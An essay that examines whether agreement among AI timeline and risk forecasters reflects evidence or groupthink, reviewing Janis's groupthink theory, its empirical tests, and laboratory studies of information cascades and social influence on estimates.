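# Groupthink and Shared Sources in Expert Forecasts of AI Timelines and Risk

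## Who forecasts AI, and what they agree on

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution, such as a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2032, because a single year doesn't show how unsure they are. A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a largely online movement interested in reasoning well, and began appearing in newspapers in 2023.

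A fairly small group of people produces most of the detailed numerical forecasts of AI timelines and risk, and many of them read, fund, employ and befriend one another. When they agree, their agreement may reflect the evidence about AI or their ties to one another. The second possibility is called groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis used for poor group judgement caused by members' striving for agreement.

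### What the numbers measure

Two people who give different years may not disagree, because they may be predicting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), lists six things a timeline can refer to. These include, in order, the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everybody's death. Years could separate the first from the last.

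Some forecasters define their milestones precisely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts dates for two. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Looser terms are more common in public debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the most capable people at nearly all of it.

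Even when the event is clearly defined, "the forecast year" can mean either the mode or the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI transforms the world within a few years, and many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would come in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and spreads the rest over the following decades has a mode of 2027 and a median well after it. A headline that reports the mode makes that person sound much more certain than they are.

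### The forecasters

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* and now revises its timelines every few months. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mostly tests what AI systems can do on their own. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR wants to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk that people lose control of frontier systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Epoch AI, a research group, collects data on computing power, training and model performance, and publishes projections based on them.

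Other producers collect opinions. Metaculus is an online platform that lets anyone enter a forecast and combines the results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs tournaments and a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the same panel questions go to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics and economics. AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, surveys thousands of researchers who have published at AI conferences. The heads of AI companies also make forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* that, by April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

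None of these groups is an ideal witness. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts up to January 2025, went through their weaknesses. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else does, and they also have funds to raise. Academic researchers understand the technology but have no particular practice at forecasting. Metaculus users seem to be people with an unusual interest in AI, and the superforecasters who answered a 2022 survey knew less about it. (80,000 Hours is not a neutral party either. It is a careers-advice nonprofit from the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and it encourages people to work on AI risk.)

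The groups also overlap. 80,000 Hours counts Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, as a separate body of opinion, and notes that one of its leaders, Eli Lifland, worked on *AI 2027*. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about the effects of faster AI research. Joint work is normal in a small field, but it means that a reader who counts organisations will overcount the separate opinions behind them.

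### Direction, dates and danger

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) summarises the view that many people in AI, AI safety and neighbouring movements have "coalesced around". On this view, AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, and the feedback will dramatically speed up progress. This process, called recursive self-improvement, will quickly lead to superintelligence, which will transform the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps by compressing a century of technological progress into a decade.

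Williams points out that each part combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale, and argues that the best sceptical arguments challenge only the second. A critic can expect slower recursive self-improvement, patchier superintelligence and a more gradual transformation, and still accept the direction. This seems right about the sceptics Williams has in mind, who include Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan. But they agree on the direction partly because Williams counts sceptics as "responsible" only if they acknowledge rapid progress in AI capabilities, which excludes anyone who denies the direction.

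Forecasters disagree widely on dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gathered several of the forecasts in November. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center, who earlier led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) opens with Patel's own forecast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects a much longer wait than Kokotajlo does.

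| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project authors | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Mowshowitz, November 2026 |
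| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Patel, November 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Patel, November 2026 |
| Metaculus users (about 1,900) | First general AI system | November 2030; range shown, March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel, November 2026 |

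The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The Metaculus question, for example, requires robotic skills that a superhuman researcher would not need. Some of the closeness among the dates at the top is recent, because several of these people revised theirs after a single METR report in early November. Mowshowitz thought these moves towards earlier dates were in the right direction and in many cases months overdue, but worried that some people were overreacting.

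In their conversation, Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about dates mainly because they disagree about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. In this scenario, the stock of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI systems use it so much more efficiently in AI research that they produce still better systems, and the loop runs long enough to fit ten years of progress into about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence does not support high confidence in this and gives it 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than he expected, including that either probability is high enough for society to need a serious plan. Erdil can consistently hold both a one-in-five chance of an explosion before 2029 and a 2040 median for full automation because his distribution has a long tail. He also works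 at a leading AI company, so the dissent on dates does not come only from people far from the technology.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dissent without giving a later date. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects on society will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slowly. A drug that AI discovers in a week still has to pass through clinical trials. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, but with a different model of progress, in which there is a "growing chasm" between tasks whose success a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents wrote. Their position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the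 Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor counted even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal".

Kapoor and colleagues also observe that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics believe superintelligence will overcome all such obstacles. If so, commercial interest cannot fully explain the belief, since the critics want to slow the business that the belief would promote, but a common intellectual background still could.

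Forecasters agree least about danger, and the conditions they attach to their estimates make it hard to tell how much they disagree. Christiano puts the chance that things end disastrously at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI safety institute, also gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that someone builds superintelligence. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Kokotajlo said that people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially, correcting Patel, who had introduced him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Outside this range, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist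 at Meta, put the risk below 0.01% in 2024, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it above 95%.

Experts and superforecasters agree more about less severe outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event, which need not mean extinction, was more likely than not by 2050.

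Views on AI vary widely across society and among the industry's most famous names, but they are more alike within the AI forecasting community, at least on direction and to some extent on dates. This community consists of the linked nonprofits, forecasting groups, forums, funders and company staff who produce most of the detailed timelines. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, describes the wider population and sees only "wildly divergent claims", from growth of 100% a year to human extinction, with no shared way to decide which deserve to be taken seriously. Williams describes the forecasting community, whose agreement still needs explaining.

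### Four ways to reach the same view

Suppose five newspapers report on the same morning that a bridge has closed. Five reporters may have gone to the bridge, or one may have gone and all five papers printed the same wire story. A reader who sees only the front pages cannot tell how many people checked. A statistician would call the wire story a confound, a second cause that produces the same observation as the cause of interest.

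Agreement among AI forecasters has at least four possible causes. The simplest is that each forecaster looked at good evidence and drew the sensible conclusion. Some of that evidence is impressive even to people with no friends in the field. Williams cites METR's finding that the time horizon of AI models on certain software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

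Forecasts can also agree because they share a source. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes how the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time-horizon measurements to predict when AI would automate coding. Many other forecasters study the same measurements. If those measurements are misleading, the forecasts based on them will tend to err in the same direction, even if every forecaster reasoned carefully and independently.

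Forecasters may also influence one another directly. One way is through deference, which means moving towards someone's view because they hold it, without assessing their reasons. A published forecast may not show how much deference has shaped it. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a p(doom) above 50% based on the arguments alone, and 10–20% after allowing for what other people think. Deference lowered his estimate, so social influence in this field does not always push forecasts towards alarm.

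People who already expect AI to change everything are more likely to take jobs in AI, join forecasting groups that discuss it and answer surveys about it. Because of this selection, a survey of such people would find strong agreement even if none of them had ever influenced another's views. 80,000 Hours suspects this kind of selection among company leaders, Metaculus users and Samotsvety.

These causes can combine. Someone may find METR's results persuasive, join an AI safety group because of them, and then drift towards the dates that colleagues give. The causes also aren't all groupthink. A field can rely on one dataset or recruit mainly believers without pressuring anyone to conform, so evidence of shared sources or selection is not by itself evidence for Janis's theory.

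Calling a belief groupthink criticizes how people came to hold it, but the belief can still be true. Stenseke (2026) writes in *Kunskapen kan förbli mänsklig, även i singulariteten*, a contribution to a Swedish debate about AI and knowledge, that the climate crisis would be no less real if Hitler had warned of it. Similarly, if five newspapers report a bridge closure from one wire story, and the agency's reporter saw the barriers go up, all five are right. Readers who learn of the shared source lose only the extra confidence that five reports seemed to give. Likewise, proof that AI forecasters had copied one another would remove a reason to believe in short timelines without giving any reason to believe in long ones.

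## Janis's theory of groupthink and the studies that tested it

Janis, who worked at Yale, wanted to know why able and experienced officials had made some of the worst decisions in recent American history. *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 article that introduced the theory, dismissed stupidity as an explanation, because the advisers who backed the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba were among the most talented people in Washington. Janis blamed "concurrence-seeking", a desire to agree that can grow strong enough in a close-knit group to override realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He modelled the word "groupthink" on the invented vocabulary of George Orwell's *1984* and meant it to sound unpleasant.

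Janis's theory of groupthink makes claims about what causes groups to agree too readily and what follows when they do. Someone who accuses AI forecasters of groupthink may mean only that they agree too readily. Researchers have been testing Janis's claims since the 1970s, and the most famous claim has held up poorly.

### How the model works

Janis's model is a causal chain that starts with antecedents, the conditions that make groupthink more likely. The central antecedent is cohesiveness, or how strongly members are attached to a group and want to remain in it. In the 1982 version of the model, as Aldag and Fuller describe it in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993), cohesiveness is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient to cause it.

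Janis grouped the other antecedents under two headings. The first, "structural faults", covers insulation from qualified outsiders who could criticise the group's judgement, a leader who promotes a preferred solution, no methodical procedure for reaching decisions, and members with similar backgrounds and ideology. The second is a stressful situation. The group may face an external threat and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, or its members may have lost confidence because they recently failed, the task is very hard, or every option seems morally wrong.

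Janis built up this list over a decade. According to Esser's (1998) research review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, the 1972 version included only cohesiveness, insulation, biased leadership and poor procedure. Janis added similar backgrounds and stress after studying the Watergate cover-up. He later added low self-esteem, which he had not found in that case.

These conditions produce concurrence-seeking, which has eight symptoms. Members believe that the group cannot fail and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts quiet, put pressure on anyone who voices doubts, and take silence for agreement. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader and other members.

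A group with these symptoms decides badly. It considers too few options and objectives, searches poorly for information, favours facts that support its plan, never re-examines the risks of that plan or the merits of the ones it rejected, and makes no preparations for failure. Success then becomes less likely. The model has 24 variables (seven antecedents, concurrence-seeking, eight symptoms, these seven defects and the final outcome), which is one reason it is so hard to test.

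Janis thought that members absorb the group's norms, dislike causing disunity, and so become inclined to believe that the plan is sound. He expected fear of punishment to fade as people came to feel accepted, so he did not think it explained why members keep quiet. He saw this pattern as a way for members to keep up one another's self-esteem and calm while they share responsibility for a vital decision. If he was right, an anonymous poll would not expose groupthink, because members would give the same opinion in private as in the meeting.

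### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against his army, and that Castro could not put down uprisings in support of the exiles. All three assumptions were wrong, and Janis criticized the advisers because none of them had questioned the CIA's planners about them.

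Arthur Schlesinger, a historian working in the White House, wrote a memorandum against the plan but said little in the meetings. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as someone raised it. When he went round the table for votes, he did not call on Schlesinger, the one person he knew had serious misgivings. Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that the president had made up his mind and not to push any further. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, failed to pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. Kennedy, Rusk and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, also agreed less than they thought. They held widely differing assumptions about the invasion but never explained their reasoning in enough detail to notice.

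Janis compared the failures he studied with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the missile crisis, Kennedy relied on essentially the same people as before but changed how they worked. Janis based many of his recommendations on these two groups' practices: leaders should hold back their own preferences at the start, outside experts should challenge the members, subgroups should meet separately, and someone should argue the opposing case.

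The pair of Cuban decisions is more informative than any of the fiascos alone, because the membership, and presumably much of the members' attachment to one another, stayed the same while the procedure changed. If cohesiveness were the main cause, the second group should have been in as much danger as the first. (The comparison isn't perfect. The second group also had a recent humiliation to learn from.)

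### Experiments on friends, strangers and leaders

Matie Flowers ran the earliest experiment in Esser's review, in 1977. Teams of undergraduates played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep discipline. Flowers varied cohesiveness by forming some teams from friends and others from strangers. The leaders had training in either an open style or a closed one, in which they pressed for their own solution and a unanimous decision. Each member also received some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could see how much private information reached the discussion.

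Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Cohesiveness affected neither, and Flowers suggested that a revised theory might drop it as a critical variable. However, Flowers did not measure the quality of the decisions, and noted that the student leaders had far less power than the leaders Janis studied. Students therefore risked much less by contradicting their leader for an hour than a president's advisers would by contradicting him.

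Later experiments varied cohesiveness in other ways and still did not support Janis's claim that it contributes to groupthink. Carrie Leana's teams decided the order in which a company should lay off six employees, and members of the less cohesive teams censored themselves more, the reverse of what Janis predicted. Leana thought that people who have worked together may feel secure enough to challenge one another. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari studied teams in a competitive business simulation and also found that the more cohesive teams censored themselves less and came up with more alternatives.

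The best support for Janis's theory came from an experiment by John Courtright, who told some teams that they would get on well and others that they probably would not. Courtright then told some teams of each kind that time was short and cooperation necessary. Under those instructions, the teams told they would get on well voiced less disagreement than the others. Cohesiveness seems to have mattered in this experiment only because the instructions were already discouraging argument.

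In a 1994 meta-analysis, Brian Mullen and colleagues statistically pooled the results of nine laboratory studies. Esser reports that they found no overall relationship between cohesiveness and the quality of decisions. Their data did suggest that cohesiveness might do harm when it rested on members' liking for one another, rather than on commitment to the task or pride in the group, and when the group was large. This exception may be relevant to a research community with many friendships, but it comes from a small set of studies, and even a large laboratory group is far smaller than a research community.

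These experiments may also have failed to create the kind of group Janis described. Marlene Turner and colleagues objected that most of the experiments did not lead participants to see themselves as a group. Strangers told they are compatible, or students who know one another, have little in common with advisers who have tied their careers and reputations to an administration.

### Historical cases, scored more strictly

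Historical groups have the real attachment that student teams lack. Esser considers *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) the most rigorous study of these groups. It covers Janis's seven cases and three others that he had suggested as likely examples: Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, the rescue of the American ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia, and the attempted rescue of American hostages in Iran.

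For each case, the researchers used a Q-sort, in which raters arrange a standard set of descriptions by how well each one fits. The raters described each group as it appeared in the main historical accounts. The researchers then compared the resulting profile with ideal profiles of groupthink, other kinds of bad decision-making, and careful decision-making. The results agreed with Janis on all seven original cases, and appeasement also matched groupthink. The *Mayaguez* and Iran decisions did not match it, so the method could produce results that contradicted Janis.

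Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in the chain. Structural and procedural faults were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to defective decisions. Cohesiveness and the stressful situation were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking, and the researchers proposed a simpler model without these two factors. The estimates rest on only ten cases, and the historians whose accounts supplied the data knew how each decision had turned out.

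Clark McCauley had reached a similar conclusion in 1989 after splitting the missile crisis into two decisions. He thought the advisers showed groupthink when they quickly agreed on a tough military response, but avoided it when they worked out what form the response should take. This left six decisions with groupthink and two without. All eight groups were cohesive, so cohesiveness did not distinguish the good decisions from the bad. This is weaker evidence against Janis than it may appear, because cohesiveness could be necessary for groupthink and still be present in every case studied. But knowing that a group is cohesive gives very little indication of whether it has groupthink.

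The table summarises the evidence in Esser's review for each antecedent.

| Antecedent | Experiments | Historical cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohesiveness | Seven studies: two found no effect, one an opposite effect, four weak or mixed support | Weak link to concurrence-seeking; present in good and bad decisions alike |
| Leader promotes a solution | Four studies in support, one mixed | Among McCauley's best predictors |
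| No methodical procedure | Three studies in support, one found no effect | A jury with a methodical procedure avoided groupthink although most other antecedents were present |
| Insulation | One study, mixed | Among McCauley's best predictors |
| Similar backgrounds | Not tested | Among McCauley's best predictors |
| Stressful situation | Some support from a few studies | Did not predict groupthink |

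Some of this evidence is thin. Only one experiment, by Moorhead and Montanari, tested insulation. The insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis would expect, but they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, contrary to his theory.

Esser thought it was too early to accept or discard the theory. He valued it mainly for the research it had prompted, though there had been little of it. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) counted roughly one empirical study a year.

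### The critics

Aldag and Fuller made a more basic complaint about how researchers choose their cases. Most support for the theory came from researchers looking for symptoms in decisions they already knew had failed. People who learn that a group failed tend to infer that it worked badly, whatever it actually did. Aldag and Fuller argued that studying only fiascos cannot establish what causes them, since successful groups might show the same symptoms.

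Janis partly answered this objection in a study with Gregory Herek and Paul Huth. They scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for defects in how American presidents and their advisers reached decisions. More defects went with worse outcomes for American interests and greater increases in international conflict. The study did not begin with a list of disasters, so the objection largely doesn't apply to it. But it tests only the last step in his theory, from poor procedure to poor results, so someone could accept its findings and still reject everything Janis wrote about cohesiveness.

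Another objection concerns closed leadership, the best-supported antecedent. A leader who promotes one solution and discourages discussion of others will, almost by definition, lead a group that considers few options, so Aldag and Fuller doubted that the leadership experiments had revealed much about causes. This seems fair for the number of solutions a team discusses, but less so for Flowers's finding on facts, because a leader can fit the definition of closed without members keeping relevant information to themselves.

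Aldag and Fuller also distinguished a strong reading of the theory, in which the whole chain must be present, from a weak one, in which a few symptoms are enough. Almost any group qualifies on the weak reading, since confidence in a decision and some pressure to agree are common in groups. Janis took the strong view, writing in 1989 that a diagnosis needs practically all the symptoms, along with the antecedents and the defects. Few of the cases meet that standard. Aldag and Fuller reviewed McCauley's six groupthink decisions and counted how often the six antecedents that varied between cases appeared. They found 21 of 36 possible appearances. Excluding Watergate, which had all six, the antecedents were absent as often as they were present.

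It is also unclear whether the eight symptoms belong together. Esser analysed answers to a commercial groupthink questionnaire and found that they fell into three clusters. Answers to questions meant to measure the same symptom were often only weakly related.

The most complete later test, Park's (2000) *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, measured all 24 variables in 64 four-person groups, using videotapes of their discussions. It supported only 2 of Janis's 23 predictions. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, an article in the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that seven other relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, and Park had nine, so the variables do seem to affect one another, but mostly not in the way Janis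 thought. However, Park's groups existed only for the study, so the study cannot show how a long-established and devoted group behaves.

*Testing the groupthink model* reports a later experiment on leadership that fits the earlier findings. Groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Filling a group with people disposed to conform made no difference, which suggests that how the leader runs the discussion matters more than the members' tendency to conform.

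The psychologist Robert Baron accepted much of this record in 2005 but argued that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis envisioned, as reported in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011). In his view, people in ordinary groups suppress doubts and drift towards a shared position even without a crisis or intense loyalty. This would explain why experimenters have had trouble linking the symptoms to Janis's antecedents. If nearly all groups show the symptoms, groups with and without the antecedents will look much the same.

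Baron's argument makes it more plausible that AI forecasters show some symptoms of groupthink, but it also makes that finding less interesting, because their critics, the superforecasters and the economists who expect little change would probably show some too. A useful accusation would need evidence that one community has the symptoms to an unusual degree, or that the symptoms have damaged its forecasts. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, describe the opposite problem, in which a group of advisers disagree so much that they decide badly or cannot act at all.

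### From a committee to a network

Janis studied small groups of officials, usually under a powerful leader, who had to choose a course of action. He thought groupthink might also appear in business and other fields, again where "small, cohesive groups make the decisions". Aldag thinks the theory was meant to apply even more narrowly, to extremely stressful situations in which severe threats, and often a lack of time, prevent careful thought.

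The AI forecasting community is a loose network whose members form beliefs. It never meets as a whole, has no chair, and does not have to settle on one answer. Kokotajlo and Erdil can hold median forecasts many years apart and still talk to each other. Several parts of Janis's model have no obvious counterpart here. A forecaster who states a probability needs no contingency plan, for instance, and one who gives some weight to every date has not rejected the alternatives the way a cabinet rejects a policy.

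The supposed error also runs in the opposite direction to the one Janis described. His groups felt invulnerable and ignored signs of danger. If forecasters who give a high p(doom) are mistaken, they have exaggerated a danger, which the illusion of invulnerability cannot explain. That illusion would be easier to apply to company staff who are confident that they can build superintelligence safely. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) suggests that the groups in both cases had a "runaway norm", which drove them towards increasingly extreme action. This account transfers more easily to forecasters, because a norm could also escalate in a network, and towards alarm as well as complacency.

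The closest experimental evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) analysed forecasts from 982 people on questions such as whether Afghanistan would sign a security agreement with the United States by a certain date. The organisers randomly assigned some people to work alone and others to teams of 12 to 15, who discussed the questions online. Team members entered their own forecasts, and the team's score was the average of its members' scores. Teams did not have to reach agreement and had no appointed leader, and most people used pseudonyms.

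The ordinary teams were slightly more accurate than the individuals, and "top teams", made up of the best forecasters from the previous year, were much more accurate. To separate the effect of joining a top team from the effect of talent, Horowitz and colleagues compared people who had narrowly qualified for one with people who had narrowly missed. An invitation raised accuracy the following year by about a quarter of a standard deviation. So discussion within a stable group can improve forecasts when its members remain free to disagree.

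AI forecasters have some of the same protections, since many publish their own numbers and can disagree with their colleagues. Publishing under their own names may also help. In an experiment that Esser describes, Marceline Kroon and colleagues had students play prison administrators after a riot. Groups whose members expected to have to justify their decisions had more trouble agreeing and took fewer risks. But people in the tournament soon learned whether they had been right and could see which teammates had the best record. Someone who predicts superintelligence in 2030 may go years without comparable feedback and can gain considerable respect during that time.

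Of Janis's antecedents of groupthink, the structural ones apply best to a network. A network can lack contact with qualified critics, or recruit people with similar backgrounds and ideology, even if it never holds a meeting. Whether this is true of AI forecasters is an empirical question. The evidence that these conditions cause poor judgement comes mainly from a handful of historical cases, so finding the conditions among AI forecasters would justify examining their forecasts more closely, but not rejecting them.

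The findings on leadership and procedure apply to AI forecasting with some adjustment. A well-known forecaster who publishes a date before others have worked out their own resembles a leader who opens a meeting with a preferred solution, although the forecaster usually has no power over readers. A similar remedy applies in both settings, which is to collect people's separate judgements before they hear anyone else's. The findings may need no adjustment for a small team within one organisation that works under a director and issues a joint forecast, because such a team is quite close to the groups Janis had in mind.

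Self-censorship could also survive online, but it would be harder to see than in a cabinet room, where an observer can count the silent members. People who say nothing online about a forecast may agree with it, doubt it, or never have read it. A reader who treats the visible posts as the whole community's opinion may therefore overestimate how much its members agree.

Cohesiveness is the part of Janis's theory that applies least well to AI forecasters, because it predicted so little even in the setting for which he proposed it. Shared houses, employers or friends are therefore poor evidence of groupthink on their own. Critics who already think short timelines are absurd can find symptoms of groupthink in a community's parties and in-jokes, just as historians who already know that an invasion failed can find them in almost any set of minutes.

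Forecasters in a network can also converge on an estimate without any desire for harmony. Some may copy an estimate out of deference to its author, and others may then copy them, until later forecasters' private evidence no longer reaches anyone else. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen among strangers who have no leader.

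## Experiments on how discussion and imitation change forecasts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. No one is trying to please the others, and everyone reasons correctly from what they can see, but the group can still end up agreeing on the wrong choice.

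### How careful people copy a mistake

Suppose forecasters take turns announcing whether AGI will arrive before or after 2035, and the two answers seem equally likely at the outset. Each forecaster has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. Ann goes first and announces the answer her evidence suggests, so Ben can work out what her evidence was. He gives the same answer if his own evidence agrees with hers. If it conflicts, he has one piece of evidence each way and tosses a coin.

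Now suppose that Ann and Ben have both said "before", and that Cara's evidence points to "after". Her evidence cancels out Ann's. Ben's answer still favours "before", because he would always have said "before" if his evidence pointed that way, and only half the time if it didn't. Cara's best guess is therefore "before", whatever her own evidence shows. Dev, who goes next, realises this and learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was, so he says "before" too, as does everyone after him. The cascade started after two people, and the group never learns what evidence anyone after Ben had.

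If Ann and Ben give different answers, their evidence must have conflicted. It cancels out, and Cara starts afresh as though she were first.

| Ann's and Ben's evidence | Chance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 4 in 9 | Cascade on the right answer |
| Both wrong | 1 in 9 | Cascade on the wrong answer |
| One right, one wrong; Ben's coin favours Ann's answer | 2 in 9 | Cascade on Ann's answer, which is right half the time |
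| One right, one wrong; Ben's coin favours his own answer | 2 in 9 | No cascade yet; Cara starts afresh |

After two people have spoken, the chance of a right cascade is 5 in 9 and the chance of a wrong one is 2 in 9. Otherwise, the next pair faces the same odds, so 2 in 7 sequences (29%) end in a wrong cascade. After ten people have spoken, fewer than one sequence in a thousand is still without a cascade.

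A forecaster who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so copying helps a little, but it wastes nearly all the evidence. If 101 forecasters wrote down their answers separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. If the same 101 people announce their answers in turn and all say "before", a listener should be only about 71% confident that the group is right, the same as after hearing just the first two answers.

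Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out that this kind of agreement is fragile because it rests on so little information that one good piece of public evidence can reverse it. Several AI forecasters moved their dates after a single METR report in November 2026, which may mean that their earlier agreement was based on little evidence. They may also have moved simply because the report was good evidence, and the shift alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

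The forecasters in the example get stuck because they can say only "before" or "after". Suppose they instead gave probabilities that AGI will arrive before 2035. Ann says 67%. Ben, whose evidence agrees with hers, says 80%. Cara, whose evidence conflicts with theirs, says 67%, and everyone after her can tell from the drop what her evidence was. AI forecasters often publish probabilities, so they should be less prone to cascades than people who say only "before" or "after". But readers can infer each forecaster's evidence only if they know how that forecaster reached the number. If Cara thinks that Ben reached 80% without hearing Ann's forecast, she will count Ann's evidence twice and say 80% too, even though her own evidence points the other way.

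Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters chose an urn by throwing a die, and participants took turns drawing a ball in private and publicly guessing which urn it came from. Cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the rounds where earlier guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. Participants earned money only for their own correct guesses, so they had no reason to agree for the sake of harmony.

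In the other rounds, somebody trusted their own ball over everyone else's guesses. This usually lowered that person's chance of guessing correctly, but it gave everyone who guessed later new evidence. A forecaster helps readers in a similar way by publishing an independent impression, the view they would hold from the arguments alone, as Geoffrey Hinton did in 2024.

### When seeing other people's guesses helps

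Most forecasters see one another's numbers and revise their own. Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues studied this in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011). They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, and had them answer each question five times. Between answers, some students saw the average of the others' guesses, some saw every guess, and some saw neither. Students who saw the others' guesses gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their collective estimate became no more accurate.

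Guesses can move closer together without their average becoming more accurate. Suppose the true answer is 10 and three people guess 4, 12 and 20. After seeing one another's guesses, they change them to 11, 12 and 13. Two of the three are now much closer to the truth, but the average is still 12. The range no longer includes the right answer, so anyone who reads the narrow range as a sign of certainty will rule out the truth. Similarly, if published AI timelines draw closer together, that alone is weak evidence that the forecasters know more than they did.

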